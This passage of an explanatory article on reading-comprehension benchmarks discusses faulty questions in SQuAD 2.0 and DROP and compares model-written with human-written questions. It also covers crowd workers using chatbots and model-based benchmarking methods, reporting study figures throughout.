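That is far above the 77.5% that much newer models averaged on the audit's original SQuAD 2.0 sample. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but training is a likely reason for the difference. Systems on the leaderboard are usually trained on SQuAD's own training questions, so they can learn its annotators' habits, including which vague questions the annotators treated as unanswerable. The models in the audit weren't trained this way. The official test could therefore contain many ambiguous questions even though some systems score highly on it.

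The audit's results from January 2025 are more informative about reading ability. These are some of the 24 models' scores on the cleaned samples, again calculated from the published error counts:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 (164 questions) | DROP (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, high effort | 97.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o, November version | 95.7% | 98.6% |
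| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 78.7% | 98.6% |
| Mistral Small | 87.2% | 88.0% |

Since o1 made no mistakes on the cleaned DROP sample, any errors it made on the original sample were on questions that the audit removed or corrected. On SQuAD 2.0, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by only two questions, so the cleaned sample is too small to tell which is better. o3-mini's low score probably comes from answering questions that have no answer, since it did very well on DROP.

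Even after cleaning, some SQuAD 2.0 questions have debatable answers. One passage says contractors have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question asks what digging a foundation prevents damage to. Twenty of the 24 models named the utility lines, and the audit counted this as wrong because it is the marking that prevents the damage, not the digging. A strict reader would agree, but many people would assume the question was badly worded and answer as the models did.

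Models have improved considerably since January 2025, so problem questions now probably cause an even larger share of the errors. Suppose a 2026 model gets 99% of the sound questions right and misses the problem questions as often as the audit's models did. Problem questions would then cause about 97% of its errors on the original SQuAD 2.0 sample and 91% on DROP. These figures use the audit's broad definition of a problem, which includes sensible questions that are merely hard to score.

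QuALITY is harder to assess because nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of it. According to the leaderboard run by New York University's MLL group, people missed 6.5% of the questions they answered. In Laitenberger and colleagues' study, GPT-4o missed 8.8% of a different sample.

If every question that people missed was faulty, and GPT-4o missed a similar share for the same reason, faults would explain about three quarters of its errors. The true figure is probably lower, because people missed more of the hard questions than of the easy ones, and at least some of those extra misses must be readers' mistakes about a long and complicated story.

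## Are questions written by language models as hard as those written by people?

Crowd workers can earn more by reusing easy question patterns to work faster. Language models cost far less and remove this incentive. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested whether questions written by a model are as hard as those written by people. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, write new versions of two benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA. DROP's original questions require counting and arithmetic, and crowd workers had to write ones that an older model would answer incorrectly.

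CondaQA, which Ravichander and Marasović helped create in 2022, tests reasoning about negation. Crowd workers wrote questions about what follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage. For example, one passage says adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and the question is whether a skull with premolars could be an adult manatee's.

The workers also wrote three edited versions of each passage, one that reworded the negation, one that changed what it applied to, and one that removed it. In one passage, a man loses nearly everything he owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, he keeps only the car, which changes the answer to whether he could still use his guitar. Being consistent on a question means answering it correctly for all four versions of the passage. People answered 91.9% of the questions correctly and were consistent on 81.6%, while OpenAI's o3-mini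 answered 72.4% correctly and was consistent on 45.9%.

### Getting valid questions from a model

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4-Turbo the crowd workers' instructions. One of the researchers checked 16 questions from each prompt against the benchmark's rules. At most 4 of the 16 CondaQA questions were valid, compared with 10 of 16 for DROP.

They then wrote new prompts that split the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model identified what the passage negated, reversed it, considered what followed from the negation, and then wrote a question. The researchers also had it write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of checks, each done by prompting the model again. One check rejected questions that simply restated the negation.

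The checks helped more than the rewriting. Only 4 of the 16 questions from the first new DROP prompt were valid, fewer than with the crowd workers' instructions. With all the checks and a list of reasoning types, all 16 were valid. A similar list cut the share of valid CondaQA questions from 81% to 38%, so a prompt that works for one benchmark may fail for another.

In larger samples, 88.7% of the DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions were valid. Both figures are lower than in the samples of 16, as expected when researchers choose the prompt that did best on a very small sample. The model removed a negation correctly 98.2% of the time, but only 65.0% of its attempts to add a reasoning step to a DROP question were valid.

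Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared pairs of generated and human-written questions and judged which better followed the benchmark's rules. They preferred the generated question in 11 of 31 CondaQA pairs and the human-written one in 10. For DROP, they preferred the generated question in 8 of 32 pairs and the human-written one in 6. The remaining pairs were ties. They also judged a slightly higher share of the generated questions valid (64.5% compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones on CondaQA, and 81.2% compared with 78.1% on DROP).

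These differences amount to one or two questions, so there was no clear preference. Gill and colleagues report a stronger preference for the generated questions when they count only pairs in which the generated question was clearly valid. But they didn't require the human-written question to be clearly valid too, which gives the generated ones an advantage.

### How models scored

For the difficulty test, the researchers kept generated questions that one of them judged valid and that at least two of three people hired through Prolific, a platform for online studies, answered the same way. This left 66 questions for DROP and 59 for CondaQA. Of the CondaQA questions, 44 had usable answers for all four passages. The table compares human-written and generated questions by F1 on DROP and by accuracy and consistency on CondaQA.

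| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA accuracy, human | CondaQA accuracy, generated | CondaQA consistency, human | CondaQA consistency, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
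| Qwen2.5 | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on those written by people. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the generated questions, gained about as much as the others, so there is no sign that it had an advantage on its own questions. On CondaQA, the average difference in accuracy was only about 7 points.

Llama 3.3 was the main exception. It was consistent on 51.2% of the human-written CondaQA questions but only 36.4% of the generated ones. With so few questions, a 15-point difference could easily be chance. The main test also put all four passages in one conversation. When each passage had its own conversation, the difference nearly disappeared, with Llama scoring 27.9% on the human-written questions and 27.3% on the generated ones.

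Gill and colleagues also warn that generated questions can change which model scores highest. On CondaQA, GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the human-written questions and the highest on the generated ones. But the top model answered only about five more generated questions correctly than the bottom model. GPT-4o also rose from last to second on the human-written questions when each passage had its own conversation, so the ranking could change even with the same questions. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both sets.

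### Was the comparison fair?

The large difference on DROP depends on an unusually hard sample of human-written questions. Gill and colleagues used only questions to which other researchers had earlier added a reasoning step. They also tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from DROP's test set, and reported scores for o3-mini and Llama 3.3 on a broader set of questions that researchers had edited in various ways:

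| Model | Human-written, small sample | Human-written, larger set | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.5 | 70.9 | 74.6 |

The generated questions were only 2 to 7 points easier than those in the larger sets. But the small sample's questions are about the same passages as the generated ones, so if those passages are unusually hard, the bigger difference is the fairer estimate. Gill and colleagues couldn't explain why the sample was so hard. Numerical answers, which get no partial credit, made up 77% of the sample and 61.6% of the whole test set, but 96.6% of the generated set.

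The screening was also unequal. The generated questions had passed checks for validity and agreement, while the human-written ones kept any faults they had. In the audit by Vendrow and colleagues, correcting or removing faulty DROP questions raised average model accuracy by about 8 points. That audit used other models and more lenient scoring, but an effect of that size would be enough to explain the whole difference on the larger sets.

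For example, a crowd worker asked how many yards Rivers, the quarterback, completed in a game. The football report gives only his touchdown passes, of 35, 5 and 25 yards, and he presumably completed others, so the answer is unclear. GPT-4-Turbo, given the same report, asked for the total distance of Nate Kaeding's field goals. That question takes at least as much arithmetic, because he kicked four, but it has one clear answer.

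DROP's original protocol filtered questions against a model, but Gill and colleagues chose not to filter their generated questions this way. This probably makes little difference, because DROP's filter accepted nearly any question that required a calculation, and most of the generated questions require one.

Scores on the small CondaQA sample were close to those on the full development set, so the sample seems representative. The human-written questions may have been harder because they were longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the model-written ones. Still, a 7-point difference on about 60 questions could come from chance or from the unequal screening.

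DROP's crowd workers also had different instructions. They had to write questions that fooled a model, while GPT-4-Turbo only had to follow the rules. Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions more valid but also easier. Each revision of the prompts to make the questions harder would have required new validity checks and answers, and the team had already paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers. The study therefore shows that a model's valid questions aren't necessarily hard, but it doesn't show that models can't write hard ones.

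### Asking a model for a chosen difficulty

In other recent studies, researchers ask language models for questions at a particular level of difficulty. *From Model to Classroom* provides the best evidence of how hard generated questions are for people, because children answered them.

In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemma 2 each wrote a set of multiple-choice questions about 12 Portuguese children's stories. A third set came from a two-step method in which a smaller model wrote the question and Gemma 2 added the options. Eighteen teachers and educational publishing staff reviewed these alongside existing human-written questions. They found no faults in 33 of the 45 questions from each of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and the human writers, compared with 25 of the 45 from the two-step method.

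The researchers removed the flawed questions from all four sets, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on DROP. They then gave the remaining 124 questions to 284 pupils. On average, the pupils missed 23.2% of the human-written questions and 19.9% of those in the easiest generated set. The differences weren't statistically significant.

GPT-4o could also predict fairly well which of its questions were hard. Pupils missed 31% of the questions it had rated above its median difficulty rating and 13% of those below. For Gemma 2, the figures were 26% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. But these were easy questions for young children, so the study provides little evidence on whether a model can write questions that challenge adults or other models.

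Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, aimed to generate questions at eight levels of difficulty. Their system sets targets for features such as vocabulary, sentence length and the reasoning each option requires. One copy of a language model drafts a passage and its options, other copies revise them, and checks identify any targets still missed. With Qwen3-32B, 92% of the system's questions met every target, compared with 2.5% of those GPT-5 produced when it had to meet all the targets in a single attempt.

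A language model and three experts judged which of two questions was harder, but nobody answered the questions to test their difficulty. The published scores imply that the language model picked the intended question about 76% of the time, compared with 65% when GPT-5 had been given only a level from one to eight, and 50% for guessing. The 76% is somewhat circular because Hwang and colleagues also used a language model's judgments to choose their eight levels. The experts agreed with the intended order for 76% of the pairs they compared, which is better evidence.

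Some of this difficulty comes from the passage, which the system rewrites with harder words and longer sentences. Sugawara and colleagues found almost no relationship between readability and the gap between human and model performance, so a question at level eight may be harder for a language learner but no harder for a strong model.

A model can also help researchers label what makes a question hard. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, tested how well eight models could judge whether a statement depends on one sentence or several, and how far its wording departs from the passage. The best models' labels agreed fairly well with those of experts, with F1 scores of 74.8 and 82.0. But models sometimes judged a statement correctly and still misidentified the sentences they relied on. These labels describe features linked to difficulty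 and don't measure how many readers answer incorrectly.

Measuring question difficulty with models is cheaper than testing people. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which several question-answering systems of varying strength answer each question. The method uses a simple form of item response theory to turn their results into difficulty scores, then trains a generator to write a question for a given passage, answer and difficulty score.

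Such scores may not apply to people, though. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models had relatively more trouble than people with numerical answers and with answers that have no Wikipedia entry.

In *KNIGHT*, Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds a network of facts from Wikipedia and makes a question harder by requiring more links between facts. They checked the two difficulty levels using models' uncertainty and people's errors. But the questions test knowledge of history, biology and mathematics rather than understanding of a given passage, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, generated them.

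None of these studies repeats the comparison on DROP or CondaQA with a stronger generator. GPT-5 was the most capable model they used to write questions, and judges' opinions are the only evidence of how hard its questions were.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Researchers can no longer be sure that crowd workers write their own questions. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. They used keystroke records and a program that recognises generated text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers did so in a similar task on Prolific in summer 2023. Asking workers not to use models and adding obstacles, such as disabling copy and paste, reduced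 use by about half.

More recent estimates vary. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% gave responses that suggested AI or other outside help, despite measures to discourage it. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. The figures are compatible because someone who has used a model may not use one in every study.

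For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written responses. That figure includes researchers who noticed only one case, so it isn't the share of text that models wrote. Researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part, which would raise the figure, but some use surely went unnoticed. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, neither of which is proof. Six of the 44 had kept such responses without treating them differently.

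None of these estimates covers writing reading-comprehension questions, but a worker can hand that task to a chatbot about as easily as a summary, by pasting in the passage and asking for five questions. SQuAD-style pay makes this tempting, because a worker who earns 12 cents per question and produces one every ten seconds makes $43 an hour instead of $9.

If generated questions are easier, a partly generated benchmark will be easier too:

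rise in average score = share of generated questions × difference in score

If a language model wrote 30% of the questions and models score 7 points higher on those than on the rest, the average score rises by about 2 points. If the difference is 20 points, the average rises by 6. Generated questions may also resemble one another even when different workers submit them, so reserving some writers for the test set, as Geva and colleagues recommend, would be less effective.

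Validators who use language models could do more damage. If most validators submit a model's answer, questions that the model gets wrong will appear to have faulty gold answers, and the researchers may discard them. The human score will also partly reflect the model's performance, which shrinks the measured gap between humans and models. Any recent benchmark with online validators faces this risk, including the generated questions that Gill and colleagues screened on Prolific, although nothing indicates that it happened there.

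SQuAD, DROP and QuALITY are older than ChatGPT, so their questions are very unlikely to have been written by a language model. For new benchmarks, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest supervised sessions or small in-house groups when human writing is essential, since no technical obstacle is certain to keep workers from using a model. A worker who can't copy the passage, for example, can still photograph the screen.

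### When people can no longer write the questions

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that as models improve, even honest human writers may soon be unable to confirm gold answers, judge long solutions or write questions that the best models fail. People may also be unable to tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. Mathematics benchmarks have gone from school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days, and each new one has needed more expertise to write and check.

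Their alternative is to have models write the questions and find each other's mistakes:

1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. The other models look for faults. If a fault in the question or the answer holds up, the question is dropped.
3. A second model answers the question, and the first either accepts the answer or points to a specific error.
4. A panel of other models decides whether the error is real. If they disagree, a person decides.

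The person only has to check one alleged error, such as a counterexample, which is much easier than checking a whole proof. An answer counts as correct if nobody finds an error that holds up, so it may still be wrong.

Marro and colleagues tested this with eight models, 352 mathematics questions and about 90 hours of human judging. Their ranking of the models agreed well with scores on human-written competitions. Models that were better at answering questions also tended to write harder ones, with a correlation of 0.69. This is some reason to expect newer models to write harder questions, though eight models is a very small sample.

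But the questions may not have been hard for the strongest models. GPT-5.4, which checked the answers, judged 16% of the lowest-scoring model's answers correct and 99% of the highest-scoring model's. The high scores are partly due to the method, which drops any question whose author can't give an answer that survives the other models' criticism.

Marro and colleagues' method, which they tested only on mathematics, would suit some reading questions better than others. If an answer says that a 300-page contract never mentions a fee, one quotation can prove it wrong, and the person checking the quotation needn't read the whole contract. But there may be no single sentence that settles why a character lied, and Marro and colleagues say their method doesn't fit subjective judgments.

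People can still check answers about short passages by reading the text, but it is harder to find enough sound questions that a strong model misses. If 5% of the questions are faulty and the model answers 99% of the sound ones correctly, the formula for adversarial collection implies that only about one in six of the questions it misses is sound.
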